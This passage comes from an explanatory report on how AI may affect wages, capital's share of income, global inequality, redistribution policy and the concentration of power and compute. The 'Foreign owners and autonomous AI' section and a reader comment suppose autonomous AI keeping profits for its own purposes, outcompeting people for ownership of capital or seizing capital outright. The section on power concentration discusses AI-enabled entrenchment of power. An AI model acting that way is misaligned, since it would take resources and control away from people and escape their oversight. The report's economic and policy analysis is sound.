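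*The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) models how wages would change if AI kept improving. It divides workers into three groups. Replaceable workers, such as customer service agents and routine coders, do tasks that AI can do. Builders, such as software architects and machine learning researchers, produce AI and are also useful elsewhere in the economy. Everyone else, including nurses, teachers and many managers, uses AI without producing it or competing with it.

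As AI improves, replaceable workers' wages fall even though the economy grows. Builders' wages rise faster than output, and the remaining workers' wages rise in line with it. The reason is that a firm will pay a replaceable worker no more than it would pay for AI that does the same task, so the worker's wage has to match the price of AI. Under competition, that price equals the cost of the labour that produces AI. Solving the two conditions together gives

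w_C / w_S = (ΦA)^(1/α)

where w_C is the builders' wage, w_S the replaceable workers' wage, A the productivity of the AI sector, α the share of its costs that goes to builders, and Φ a constant that depends only on α. If builders account for half the costs, doubling A makes the wage ratio four times as large.

The formula does not include the number of workers in each group. Retraining coders as AI engineers would raise their wages but would not narrow the gap between the groups, because the additional engineers would produce more AI and replace more coders. This result assumes that AI competes perfectly with replaceable workers. If customers still preferred a human for some tasks, the gap would be smaller.

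### The IMF's estimates for Britain

*AI Adoption and Inequality* (Rockall, Tavares and Pizzinelli, 2025), an IMF working paper, combines the effects on wages and capital in one model. It starts from a survey of the incomes and assets of 28,588 British employees. About 60% of workers at the 90th percentile of income are in occupations where AI can do a large share of the tasks, compared with 15% at the 10th percentile. Earlier automation mostly affected low earners. But high earners also own the most wealth, hold more of it in shares and other assets that AI could make more valuable, and do work that AI is more likely to assist.

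The model divides each occupation into tasks. AI increases the share of tasks that capital can do, written α_z for occupation z. The wage is

w_z = (1 − α_z) × η_z × Y / l_z

where η_z is the occupation's weight in the economy, l_z the number of people in it, and Y total output. Suppose AI reduces the share of an occupation's tasks that people do from 60% to 50%, and total output rises by 10%. Wages in that occupation fall by about 8%, while wages in an occupation that AI leaves alone rise by 10%.

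Since nobody knows how much income AI will move to capital, the researchers first assume the same shift that automation caused between 1980 and 2014. They then allow AI to make some workers more productive, which mainly helps middle and high earners. In a third version, firms choose how much AI to use based on its cost. Changes in the Gini coefficients and the capital share are in percentage points.

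| | Automation, 1980–2014 | AI replaces tasks | AI also assists workers | Firms choose how much AI to use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gini of wages | +2.05 | −1.73 | −0.22 | −3.91 |
| Gini of wealth | +6.89 | +7.18 | +7.16 | +13.67 |
| Capital's share of income | +5.5 | +5.5 | +5.5 | +10.2 |
| Output | +9.6% | +10.6% | +10.6% | +20.7% |
| Average wages | +0.2% | +0.2% | +0.2% | −0.5% |

Wage inequality in Britain falls in every AI scenario, though only slightly if AI assists high earners. Wealth inequality rises in every scenario. It rises most when firms choose how much AI to use, because they save the most by replacing expensive workers and so adopt more AI. The highest earners lose wages, but their investments gain them more than they lose. A government that tracked only wages would therefore see inequality fall and miss the rise in wealth inequality.

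The model does not let workers lose their jobs or change occupation, and it omits new occupations that AI might create. Including these could change the results. The fall in wage inequality is particularly uncertain, because it almost disappears if AI helps the workers it affects. *Challenges and opportunities posed by artificial intelligence for income inequality*, from the Irish research institute ESRI, does allow for job losses. It finds that the Gini for income is likely to rise in any scenario, as some people lose their jobs while others gain higher wages and investment income.

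### The falling labour share

In the United States, the share of income that goes to workers is at a record low on two measures. One is the amount businesses outside farming pay for labour, divided by the value of their output. This share fell from 66.2% at the end of 1960 to 53.7% in the first quarter of 2026 (Phillips 2026, *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*), then to 52.8% in the second quarter (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*). In the third quarter it was 1.6% lower than a year before, according to FRED, a database of official statistics (*Nonfarm Business Sector*, 2026).

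The other measure is employees' pay and benefits as a share of all income earned in the country, including income from housing and government. It was 49.6% in the third quarter of 2026. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half of this income.

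Most of this decline came before generative AI. EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026) describes a speech in which the Federal Reserve official Michael Barr said that the labour share of business income stayed between 60% and 65% from the Second World War until 2001, when it began to fall. The fall in the year to the second quarter of 2026 was about one percentage point. AI may have contributed to it, but the totals do not show how much was due to AI rather than other causes, such as weaker competition between firms.

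In the third quarter of 2026, business output rose at an annual rate of 3.7% while hours worked rose at only 0.1%, according to the first estimate in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). The labour share can fall while wages rise. If output per worker rises by 10% and wages by 5%, a labour share of 53% drops to about 51%.

Older European evidence links AI to the labour share more directly. *AI and the Distribution of Income Between Capital and Labour* (Naked Capitalism, 2026) presents research comparing regions' specialisation in AI patents with changes in their labour shares between 2000 and 2017. The income share of medium- and high-skilled workers fell most, mainly because of their wages rather than job losses. Low-skilled workers' share fell less, largely because more of them found work. This matches the IMF model, in which high earners lose wages to AI, but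 the European evidence concerns AI much less capable than today's.

### How ownership becomes inequality

Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, explain why the distribution of capital matters more as machines do more of the work. Income in their model comes from physical capital (K), which includes computers and robots, from human cognitive work (H), and from AI software (AI). Each source has a share of national income, written π, and the three shares add up to 1. Each also has a spread across the population, written σ², which is the variance of the logarithm of people's holdings relative to the average. The spread is zero if everyone holds the same amount. Inequality is then

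σ²(ln y) = π_K² σ²(ln k) + π_H² σ²(ln h) + π_AI² σ²(ln ai) + 2π_Kπ_H Cov(ln k, ln h) + 2π_Kπ_AI Cov(ln k, ln ai) + 2π_Hπ_AI Cov(ln h, ln ai)

The covariances (Cov) are positive if the same people tend to have a lot of two things, for example capital and valuable skills.

Income from human work is the least unequal, because people differ in skill and schooling but each has only one brain. Capital income is more unequal, since people can accumulate capital without limit and leave it to their children. Income from AI software is the most unequal, because training the best models is so expensive that a few companies dominate the market.

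A change in income shares has a large effect on inequality even if nobody's skills or property change. Suppose the spread is 0.4 for human work and 2.0 for capital, the covariance between them is 0.5, and AI software earns nothing. The formula gives 0.70 when capital receives 40% of income, 1.23 when it receives 70%, and 2.00 when it receives everything.

Like the mean log deviation, this formula cannot include people who own nothing, and about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. The paper also uses a formula for disposable income, which is the total of each person's wages, capital income, AI income and government transfers after tax. This formula leads to the same conclusion about capital.

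### Who earns what as AI improves

How much people earn from wages, capital and AI profits depends on how well AI can replace human cognitive work. An input earns a large share of income if production cannot grow without it.

If AI remains a tool that people have to operate, human work stays scarce and keeps a stable share of income. AI software becomes abundant, so its share rises at first and then shrinks toward zero. Inequality rises and falls with that share, returning toward its earlier level.

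If AI can fully automate some essential tasks but not others, workers move to the remaining tasks, where their pay rises. The temporary increase in inequality may last longer, but in the long run human work still limits growth and keeps its share of income.

Transformative AI would change this result. Once AI could do every essential task, the supply of computers and robots, rather than of people, would limit production. Software is cheap to copy, but each copy needs hardware to run on. Physical capital's share of income would therefore approach 100%, and income inequality would approach inequality in the ownership of capital. Income inequality might exceed that level for a time, while AI companies earned high profits from their software.

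The model shows the direction of change but not its size or timing. It also assumes that the distribution of each income source stays the same, so it cannot show whether capital would become more concentrated.

### Foreign owners and autonomous AI

Growiec and colleagues consider policy from three perspectives. For the world as a whole, all profits stay within the population. In a country behind the technological frontier, foreigners own part of the capital and AI, and their profits leave the country. Where autonomous AI partly runs the economy, it keeps some of the profits and spends them on its own purposes, such as building more computers.

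Domestic inequality is the same whether profits go to foreigners or to an autonomous AI. If ten residents each earn 10 from work and one of them also earns 50 from capital, that person receives 60 out of 150, or 40% of all income. If a foreign company or an AI then takes over the capital without paying for it, every resident earns 10 and inequality disappears, but national income falls by a third.

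Within-country inequality is therefore a misleading guide for a country that does not own its AI, because inequality falls as the country gets poorer. Comparing national incomes would show the loss to foreign owners, but not the income that people everywhere had lost to AI, because it only compares people with each other.

If autonomous AI respected human property, separate human and AI economies could exist side by side. Growth would be fast, but AI would receive nearly all of it. Inequality among people might decline again as the human economy stagnated. If AI seized the capital, it would decide what people received, and taxes and transfers would no longer matter.

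### Trammell and Patel on capital

In their December 2025 essay *Capital in the 22nd Century*, the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argue that ownership would become steadily more concentrated after full automation. They think Thomas Piketty was wrong about the past when he claimed that inequality tends to keep rising because rich people save more and earn higher returns. Capital was of little use without workers, so as the rich accumulated more of it, its return fell and wages rose, which limited the rise in inequality.

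Advanced AI and robots would remove that limit, because machines could operate other machines and additional capital would stay useful. In the United States, capital is already far more concentrated than income. The Gini coefficient is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth, and probably well over 0.9 for shares in public companies. The richest 1% of households own 54% of those shares, and the poorest half own 1%. Poorer Americans hold much of their wealth in their homes, which contribute nothing to an automated economy.

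Trammell and Patel estimate that the income Gini could reach about 0.95 even if everyone then saved the same share of income and earned the same return. The highest on record is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. With unequal returns, the gap would keep growing. If two people start with the same sum and reinvest everything, after 50 years the one earning 7% a year will have more than two and a half times as much as the one earning 5%. Many of the best returns come from private companies that small investors cannot buy into. These companies' share of American corporate capital rose from 8% in 2000 to 19%.

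Today, new entrepreneurs displace some old fortunes, but that would stop if AI founded the companies instead. Children could no longer work their way up, so their economic position would depend on what they inherited.

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that capital's share could rise a great deal but disputes that it would reach 100%. That would require either machines that replace people perfectly in every task or capital that keeps growing forever. Investment stops adding to the stock of capital once the return no longer covers both what owners could earn elsewhere and the value their machines lose. Fast progress makes machines lose value sooner, because better ones replace them. Suppose a robot costs $100,000 and its owner could earn 5% elsewhere. The robot has to earn $15,000 a year if it loses 10% of its value annually, and $35,000 if it loses 30%, which is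 one estimate for AI chips. Capital's share might then settle at 60% or 70%.

This is a good objection to the most extreme forecast, but it matters less for policy. In the example above, a rise in capital's share from 40% to 70% increased inequality by about three-quarters, so a government would have reason to act long before labour's share reached zero.

Albrecht also objects that taxing capital hurts workers as long as they still contribute to production. If savers will invest only when they keep a 4% return, a 20% tax on returns means an investment has to earn 5% before tax. Firms then buy fewer machines, and workers with fewer machines produce and earn less. The loss is larger when machines and workers are easy to substitute for each other, which is the situation AI creates. But Albrecht's argument concerns wages, and workers could also receive the tax revenue. Whether they gain overall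 depends on how much investment falls and how much of their income comes from work.

A reader commenting on the essay objects instead that AI, rather than rich families, would end up owning the capital, because it would understand new kinds of assets better than human investors and could outcompete them. That outcome matches the autonomous AI economy that Growiec and colleagues describe, and taxing rich people would do little to prevent it.

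### Which policies suit which scenario

A government that prioritized reducing inequality within its country would try to spread both the ownership of capital and the income from it. Universal basic income pays everyone a regular sum without conditions, while universal basic capital gives every resident a stake in productive assets. Growiec and colleagues compare these and other policies by the level of inequality an economy would approach in the long run under each.

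| Scenario | Main recipients of income in the long run | Policies the model favours |
|---|---|---|
| AI as a tool | Workers and owners of capital, in stable shares | Universal basic capital, or a capital tax that funds a basic income; without either, inequality still returns toward its earlier level |
| Automation of some essential tasks | Workers and owners of capital, after a longer rise in AI profits | The same, with a tax on AI use as a temporary addition |
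| Transformative AI that people control | Owners of computers, robots and other physical capital | Universal basic capital, or taxes on capital that fund a basic income growing with capital income |
| Partly autonomous AI economy | Increasingly, the AI itself | The same policies, but they reach only the capital that people still own |

Universal basic capital is the only policy in the comparison that makes ownership more equal. Its payments grow automatically with the economy. People must not be able to sell their stakes, or ownership would become concentrated again. But if a government required firms to hand over new shares each year, investors would expect it and might invest less, as they would under a tax.

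Growiec and colleagues argue that a basic income does not change inequality until one considers who pays for it. This is true of absolute inequality but not of the Gini, which falls from 0.25 to 0.125 if two people who earn 10 and 30 each receive another 20. Under either measure, it matters which tax funds the payment and whether the payment is indexed to average income. A fixed payment of $10,000 is an eighth of an average income of $80,000. After 20 years of growth at 10% a year, it would be less than 2% of the average.

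A capital tax could greatly reduce output while most people still work. Rockall and colleagues add a 15% tax to the version of their model in which firms choose how much AI to use, and share the revenue equally among households as a basic income. The Gini for wealth falls by 3.7 points, and the Gini for wages plus basic income by 3.4 points. The poorest households gain, but output falls by 26.9% and average wages by 11.8%. AI had raised output by 20.7%, so Britain would end up about 12% poorer than with neither AI nor the tax. That loss is surprisingly large for a tax that raises 5.6% of output, and other models could give a much smaller one. Still, the result suggests that governments should raise capital taxes as the labour share falls, rather than impose high rates now.

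Owners of capital can also move new investment abroad. At a 5% return, it takes around a decade of reinvested profits before a low-tax country has twice as much of an investor's capital as a high-tax one, but at a 100% return it takes one year. Trammell and Patel therefore want countries to agree on a global, progressive capital tax, though they concede that agreement would be hard to reach. They also favour higher taxes on large inheritances, which discourage saving less than taxes on money people will spend themselves, because people care less about money they leave to heirs.

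Other taxes are easier to collect but reduce inequality less:

- Consumption taxes do not discourage investment if their rate stays constant. Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood expect them to work well during the transition, but less well if AI comes to use much of what the economy produces.
- Land and energy taxes are hard to avoid by moving abroad. Natural resources earn less than 5% of income, however, which limits the revenue.
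- A tax on AI use, for example on each unit of text a model produces, could reduce inequality more than a capital tax at first, because AI profits are so concentrated. Its effect would fade as software's share of income shrank.

Tax authorities would also have to decide what counts as AI. Equitable Growth, an American research organisation, points out in *Tackling AI, taxation, and the fair distribution of AI’s benefits* that they have no agreed way to measure it as an asset, as income or as an activity, and that large technology companies already shift profits to low-tax countries. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed selling permits to build computers and robots and paying the revenue to citizens as a dividend. Selling permits would avoid part of this problem, because the government would collect the money before the owners earned any profit.

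Growiec and colleagues do not model worker protection, but their scenarios show when it would help. Wage insurance, retraining and unemployment benefits matter while people still earn much of their income from work, but they cannot replace redistribution from capital after that. Jackson and Kanik find that taxing builders and paying the money to replaceable workers could leave all workers better off than before AI. The tax rate needed just to preserve replaceable workers' previous living standards rises at first, then falls as builders become so rich that a smaller share of their pay is enough. Sharing the gains equally requires a rate that keeps rising. If one company controls AI, taxing its profits is not enough at first, because they are too small to compensate the workers it displaces.

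Governments could also steer AI toward helping workers instead of replacing them. In the Growiec model, keeping AI a tool would prevent the lasting rise in inequality that transformative AI causes. Governments could encourage this by taxing labour less and digital capital more, so that firms no longer save tax by replacing a worker with software that does the job no better. Trammell and Patel doubt that steering could work permanently. If the economy keeps growing and workers keep their share of it, wages keep rising, and so does the profit from building a machine that replaces them. Steering would then delay the shift of income from labour to capital, giving governments time to spread ownership before owners could easily move their investments elsewhere.

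## Inequality among all people in the world

In December 2025 and January 2026, two research groups published estimates of inequality among all people in the world that seem to conflict. One found that inequality has fallen steeply since 2000, while the other found extreme inequality, with the fastest growth at the very top.

### Why the two estimates disagree

Crespo Cuaresma, Kharas and Suman (2026), in *The present and future of global inequality*, use spending data from the company World Data Lab for 194 countries and economies. They find that in 2000 the average person in the world's top tenth consumed about 40 times as much as the average person in the poorest half. The ratio fell to about 20 in 2020 and 18 in 2025. The poorest half's share of world consumption rose from 7% to 12%, and this group now spends more than the richest 1%.

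According to the World Inequality Report, the top tenth received 53% of the world's pre-tax income in 2025 and the poorest half received 8%. Since 1980 the poorest half's income has grown by 1.8% a year, but the income of every group from the top 0.1% upwards has grown faster.

The two groups disagree less about the trend than their conclusions suggest, because both also calculate the same ratio between the top tenth and the poorest half. Dividing each share of income by the percentage of people who receive it gives (53/10) / (8/50), or about 33 (31 before rounding). In 1980 the top tenth received 52% and the poorest half 6%, a ratio of just over 40, so this ratio has fallen in the income data too. The top tenth contains 556 million adults, many of them in rich countries where incomes grew slowly, so the group's average doesn't show the much faster income growth of the 5.6 million adults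 in the top 0.1%.

The ratio still differs a great deal, at 18 for consumption and 31 for income. Bothe, Chancel and colleagues (2025), in *Global Income Inequality by 2050*, find that taxes and transfers lowered the income ratio by 19% in 2023. That would bring 31 down to 25 and close almost half of the gap. Much of the rest probably comes from saving, since rich people spend a smaller part of their income, and from surveys that miss the rich.

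The two groups also count different people. The World Inequality Lab (2025) includes only adults over 20 and splits income equally within couples, while World Data Lab counts everyone. Poor families tend to have more children, so counting children should raise the consumption ratio and narrow the gap between the two estimates.

The World Inequality Lab combines surveys with tax records and scales the result up to match national income, which assigns to individuals the profits that companies keep. In *Global Inequality and Economic Growth*, a World Bank paper, Garcia Rojas, Yonzan and Lakner (2025) decline to use these figures. They object that poor countries have few useful tax records, so the corrections there depend on strong assumptions, and that users cannot separate the correction for missing rich people from the scaling up to national accounts. They acknowledge that their own surveys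 understate top incomes and that spending surveys miss some purchases of durable goods.

In World Data Lab's podcast episode *The world is more equal than you think*, Homi Kharas defends the use of consumption, arguing that people's welfare depends on things like health care and schooling, and that estimates of wealth are imprecise and volatile. This is a good reason to use consumption to judge the living standards of the poor, but consumption is a bad way to track AI profits. Kharas and his co-authors point out that about half a million people with more than $30 million each dominate the ownership of AI businesses. If their profits doubled and they reinvested the money, spending data would barely change.

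### How much of the inequality lies within countries

Crespo Cuaresma and colleagues are inconsistent about how much of global inequality now lies between countries and how much lies within them. In their text, they put the between-country share at about 70% in 2000 and project that the within-country share will exceed half by the mid-2030s, but in the title of one figure they write that it already does.

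The text is more likely to be right. In Milanovic's data, inequality within countries made up 45% of the global mean log deviation (MLD) in 2018. He finds that the between-country part stopped falling at about that time, so the within-country share probably did not jump in the next few years.

But the figure's title does fit the World Inequality Lab's data. Bothe and colleagues use a Theil index of pre-tax income and find that the within-country share of global inequality rose from 42% in 1980 to 65% in 2023. They also calculate that in 1980, equalising average incomes across countries would have raised the poorest half's share of world income by 14 percentage points, and equalising incomes inside every country would have raised it by 3. In 2023 the gains would have been about 6 and 15 points. A policymaker who accepts the income data therefore has much more reason to worry about who owns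 AI inside each country.

### What this measure adds

Changes in China, India and a few large African countries affect global individual inequality far more than changes elsewhere, because so many people live there. Population-weighted measures of inequality between countries put the same weight on these countries, but global individual inequality also depends on who within each country gains.

Milanovic calculates that with a global Gini of 60 points, a small income gain lowers the Gini if it goes to someone below about the 81st percentile of world income, and raises it otherwise. In 2018 the dividing line was about 12,000 PPP dollars a year per household member. A quarter of China's urban population and 4% of its rural population were above it. On average, China's growth therefore now has a close to neutral effect on global inequality, and it can still lower inequality only if it mostly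 reaches rural people and poorer city dwellers.

Under this rule, if AI cost well-paid Indian programmers above the line part of their income, the global Gini would fall even though nobody had gained. The between-country gap would widen at the same time, because India's average income would fall.

India and the large African countries now matter most for further reductions in global inequality. Average consumption in India rose from about a sixteenth of the American level in 2000 to about an eighth now. Africa's record is weaker. Milanovic finds only six African countries where income per head has grown by at least 5% a year for five years in a row since 1950, and of these only Ethiopia has a large population. He warns against too much pessimism, since prominent economists in the 1960s made equally gloomy forecasts about Asia.

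The economists Paul and Sumner show that the past improvement depended heavily on China and India. The population-weighted Gini for gaps between countries fell from about 0.68 in 1990 to 0.44 in 2015 and has been flat since. Excluding them, it rose from about 0.55 in 1990 to more than 0.62 in 2024.

Global individual inequality also depends on who owns AI companies. Suppose an AI company earns $1 billion in profit from customers in India. If its shareholders are American, the money leaves India and the gap between the two countries widens, which would not happen if the shareholders were India's richest families. Global individual inequality rises by about the same amount in both cases, because the profit goes to people near the top of the world distribution. It would fall only if poorer people received the money, for example through a public fund.

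The World Inequality Lab estimates that about 1% of global GDP flows from poorer to richer countries each year because rich countries earn higher returns on their investments and pay less interest on their debts. This is nearly three times the value of development aid. Payments to foreign owners of AI companies could add to this flow.

### Will global inequality start to rise again?

Kanbur, Ortiz-Juarez and Sumner (2022), in *The Global Inequality Boomerang*, argue that the growth that lowered global inequality will eventually raise it. They imagine a world of three countries, one poor, one in the middle and one rich, with population shares x₁, x₂ and x₃ and average incomes y₁, y₂ and y₃. If only the middle country grows, the between-country part of the MLD (L) falls until that country's income reaches the average income of everyone outside it:

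y₂ = (x₁y₁ + x₃y₃) / (x₁ + x₃)

Beyond that point, L rises. Suppose the poor and middle countries each have 40% of the people and the rich one has 20%, with average incomes of 3,000 in the poor country and 45,000 in the rich one. As the middle country's average income grows from 3,000, L falls from 0.79 to 0.50 at the turning point of 17,000, then rises to 0.62 at 45,000. L rises in the second stage because the middle country's growing lead over the poor one outweighs its continued catching up with the rich one.

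Four groups of researchers have projected what will happen in the real world.

| Projection | What it measures | Main assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kanbur and colleagues, to 2040 | Income or consumption in surveys | Each country grows at its 1990–2019 average rate, and inequality inside it stays the same | Inequality falls until the late 2020s, then rises |
| Garcia Rojas and colleagues, to 2050 | Income or consumption in surveys | Several scenarios for growth and inequality | The decline slows in most scenarios, but inequality may rise if past trends continue |
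| Bothe and colleagues, to 2050 | Income after tax, including top incomes | Each income group keeps receiving the same share of its country's growth | The poorest half's share rises from 9.7% to 11.1%, and the top 1%'s share by 0.5 points |
| Crespo Cuaresma and colleagues, to 2035 | Consumption | Countries' living standards continue to converge | The ratio of the top tenth to the poorest half keeps falling |

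The projected reversal depends heavily on China. When Kanbur and colleagues leave both China and India out of their main projection, inequality falls slightly through 2040. If China's growth slowed, the turning point would come later. They describe their growth rates as indicative assumptions, not forecasts. In another version, the incomes of the poor and rich within each country grow at the different rates seen in recent surveys, and inequality starts to rise well before 2030. Oxfam America describes a later update by the same economists in which inequality rises whether the recovery from the pandemic is weak or strong.

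Garcia Rojas and colleagues caution that the standard growth scenarios, which Bothe and colleagues also use, are very optimistic about low-income countries given their past performance. The fast decline in global inequality from 2003 to 2018 has more likely than not ended, but the evidence for a lasting rise is weaker.

None of the four projections includes AI as a separate factor. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that AI could widen gaps both between and within countries, but it does not estimate the combined effect on inequality among individuals. A rough calculation can show which of the two gaps is likely to matter more.

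In the high case of the IMF's model, AI raises world output by nearly 4% over ten years. Most people live in countries that gain less, and the population-weighted average gain is about 3.3%. The between-country part of the MLD rises by roughly the difference, or 0.006, which is less than 1% of the 2018 global MLD of 0.71.

Now suppose that the richest tenth in every country receives 35% of income and AI moves another 3% of national income to them from everyone else. The other nine-tenths then receive 62% instead of 65%. The MLD inside each country rises by

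0.9 × ln(65/62) − 0.1 × ln(38/35) = 0.034

and so does the global MLD. This is about six times the between-country effect, and it would reverse two-thirds of the fall in the global MLD between 2013 and 2018.

The 3% is an assumption, and AI would probably shift less income in poor countries, where it affects fewer jobs. But even a 1% shift would add 0.011. If AI's effect on growth is as modest as the IMF expects, inequality among all people in the world will depend more on who receives the profits within each country than on which countries grow fastest.

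### Gains that income data miss

A cheap or free AI service appears in income data only if it changes what people earn or spend. A farmer who sells a larger harvest after getting free advice has a higher income, which a survey can record. A mother who gets reliable medical advice she could never have afforded has the same income and spending as before, although her family is better off. Price comparisons do not solve this, because a free service has no price to compare.

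If a government pays for the service, household spending does not change, so a consumption survey misses the benefit. A method that assigns all national income to individuals counts the service at its cost. Under that method, the text-message mathematics tutor in Ghana would count as about $5 per student, however much the students learned.

These hidden gains would reduce relative inequality only if they were proportionally larger for the poor. The median income in 2018 was between 3,000 and 5,000 PPP dollars a year. For someone with $4,000, a service worth $100 a year is a gain of 2.5%. Someone with $60,000 would need a service worth $1,500 a year for the same proportional gain. A basic health or tutoring service could easily favour the poor. AI agents that do professional work might not, since people with high incomes have more valuable work to give them.

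The gains also require people to use the service, and very few people in low-income countries were using ChatGPT in 2025. Free advice can't replace lost pay, because someone who loses $500 in wages and gains advice worth $500 still has less money for food and rent. Researchers could avoid guessing what a free service is worth by measuring its results directly, such as how much children learn or how many survive.

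### Paying people across borders

A policymaker who put this measure first would try to move income directly from the world's richest people to its poorest, whatever their nationality. The richest 1% receive about 20% of world income and the poorest half 8%. Even a transfer of 1% of world income from the first group to the second would raise the poorest half's income by an eighth, and it would cost the richest 1% a twentieth of theirs.

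The obvious objection is that no world body can force companies or governments to pay. How serious this is depends on the policy.

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe et al., 2020) proposes that AI companies promise in advance to give away part of any profits that become enormous compared with the world economy. Suppose the threshold is $1 trillion a year, a little under 1% of world output, and a company that earns $2 trillion gives away 20% of the excess. Shared equally among 8.2 billion people, that $200 billion would be about $24 each. If it went only to the roughly 820 million people who live on less than $3 a day, each would receive about $240, more than a fifth of what they now live on in a year.

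No company has ever earned enough to trigger a windfall clause, so promising to share such profits costs little today. A company could make the promise legally binding, and its home country's courts could then enforce it without a world body. But the company might move its profits to a subsidiary that had not signed, or its government might tax the money first. Rivals that refused to sign would also have more money to invest. A windfall clause is worth having as insurance, but poor countries could not rely on it.

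A global dividend would pay everyone in the world a regular sum, perhaps from taxes on AI use. The objection is strongest here, because the United States and China would have to tax their own companies to benefit foreigners. In *The Global Justice Platform*, Bothe, Chancel and colleagues (2026) propose a Global Justice Fund to pay for large investments in dealing with climate change, and this fund would face the same difficulty.

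In *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) are pessimistic about benefit sharing for several reasons. Governments treat AI as a matter of national security, countries have no common rules for sharing it, and companies see little profit in poor markets. Many poor countries also lack the infrastructure and skills to use AI. Earlier agreements to share the benefits of genetic resources and space technology did little for poorer countries. Wiaterek and Snoeij also fear that the United States and China would use benefit sharing to win influence, making recipients more dependent on them.

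They suggest that countries with large markets could bargain for better terms, and give India, OpenAI's second-largest market, as an example. India could also act without an international agreement by taxing its residents' AI use and paying them a dividend. This would keep some of the profits in the country, though it would make AI more expensive for Indian users. Smaller countries would have less power to do the same, because a company could leave.

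Cash transfers across borders are easier to start because one government, company or charity can make them alone. The charity GiveDirectly already sends money to poor households' mobile phones in several African countries. Donors still need the host government's permission and a reliable way to find the poorest people, some of whom have no phone. The main weakness is that the payments depend on the donor's goodwill and can stop at any time. A donor could reduce this risk by putting shares in AI companies into a trust that pays out the returns, so that later managers or governments could not easily cancel the payments.

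Migration also needs no world body, since any country can admit more people. It can raise incomes by far more than most transfers, and few people can cross the income gap between poorer and rich countries without moving. Milanovic finds that in 2018 only 2.9% of people in poorer countries other than China had an income above the median in rich countries, and only 1.4% of people in rich countries had an income below the median in those poorer countries.

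The obstacle to more migration is political opposition in rich countries, and AI could strengthen it. If AI lowered wages, migrants would gain less from moving, and local workers would be more likely to see them as competitors. A country that paid its residents a dividend from AI profits would also have a new reason to keep people out, because each arrival would reduce everyone else's payment. Governments could require newcomers to wait some years for the dividend. Meanwhile, migrants would still gain from higher wages, as long as employers needed their work.

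## Concentration of power

Capital taxes, public funds and cross-border payments last only as long as the people who control the money allow them. Power concentration is about who those people are and whether anyone else can overrule them. It is harder to measure than income because no survey records how much power a household has.

### What counts as extreme concentration

The sociologist Max Weber defined power as the probability that one person in a social relationship can carry out their will despite resistance. Stead and Hobbs base their definition on his in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*. Under both definitions, an actor has power over particular people in particular matters. For example, a chip maker can stop an AI company from training its next model but, unlike a government, cannot arrest the company's directors.

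Stead and Hobbs call a concentration of power extreme if AI enables one actor or a small group to acquire power, they use it to severely disempower a majority of people, and the new order becomes so entrenched that nobody can contest or reverse it.

An actor can gain power by having better models than anyone else, more hardware, or a better position to use AI that everyone has. For example, a secret police force gains more from a surveillance tool than its critics would, because it already has officers and prisons. People can lose political power, as when a coup ends elections, but they can also lose economic power, military power or control over information.

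Power becomes entrenched when the usual ways of losing it stop working. Rulers have lost power because allies deserted them, workers and soldiers refused to cooperate, rivals overtook them, or they died. Stead and Hobbs describe how AI could weaken each of these checks, for example by preserving a leader's values in systems that outlive the leader.

A company that led the AI market for two years and then lost its lead would meet only the first condition. A general who used AI weapons to seize one small country might meet all three in that country, but most of the world's people would keep whatever power they had. *Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, uses an even stricter standard, in which a few people make all the important decisions about the future.

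Researchers can use compute shares as evidence about acquisition and democracy ratings as evidence about disempowerment. Entrenchment is the hardest of the three conditions to measure because it depends on whether future challengers would fail.

### Shares of compute

Compute is an obvious candidate measure because the most capable AI needs a great deal of it and outsiders can estimate who has it. The research institute Epoch AI counts compute in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same computing power. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 Google owned around 5 million, about a quarter of the world total, while Microsoft owned almost 3.5 million, Amazon about 2.5 million, Meta about 2.25 million and Oracle just over 1 million.

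Epoch AI found that these five companies' combined share rose from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025, while all Chinese companies together owned just over 5%. It estimates that Amazon, Microsoft and Google together own about 55%, though Stead and Hobbs write that the three control more than two-thirds.

The owners are often not the users. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of their compute from cloud companies, while Google and Meta use much of theirs for purposes such as choosing which advertisements to show. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute the five leading AI developers were using in December 2025:

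| Developer | H100-equivalents in use | 90% range | Share of the five developers' total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 28% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 26% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 19% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 16% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 10% |

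The ranges are wide because most of these companies disclose little. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), the Anthropic figure relies mainly on a memo in which OpenAI estimated Anthropic's data-centre capacity for investors. DeepMind's share of Google's AI compute could be anything from a third to two-thirds, so it is uncertain whether OpenAI or DeepMind had more compute.

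The figures also go out of date quickly. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that new AI computing capacity is doubling every nine months. Epoch AI's Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. That spending has been growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, so Anthropic has probably closed part of the gap.

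A company's share of compute does not show who depends on whom. Anthropic rents compute from Google, a competitor that could in principle withhold it. Companies further up the supply chain may have even more leverage. Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia accounted for 83% of AI chip sales by value in the first quarter of 2026, and that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced semiconductors. TSMC does not appear in any ranking of compute owners, but if it stopped production, none of them could expand for long.

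### The Herfindahl index

Economists often summarise market shares with the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squared shares:

H = Σᵢ sᵢ²

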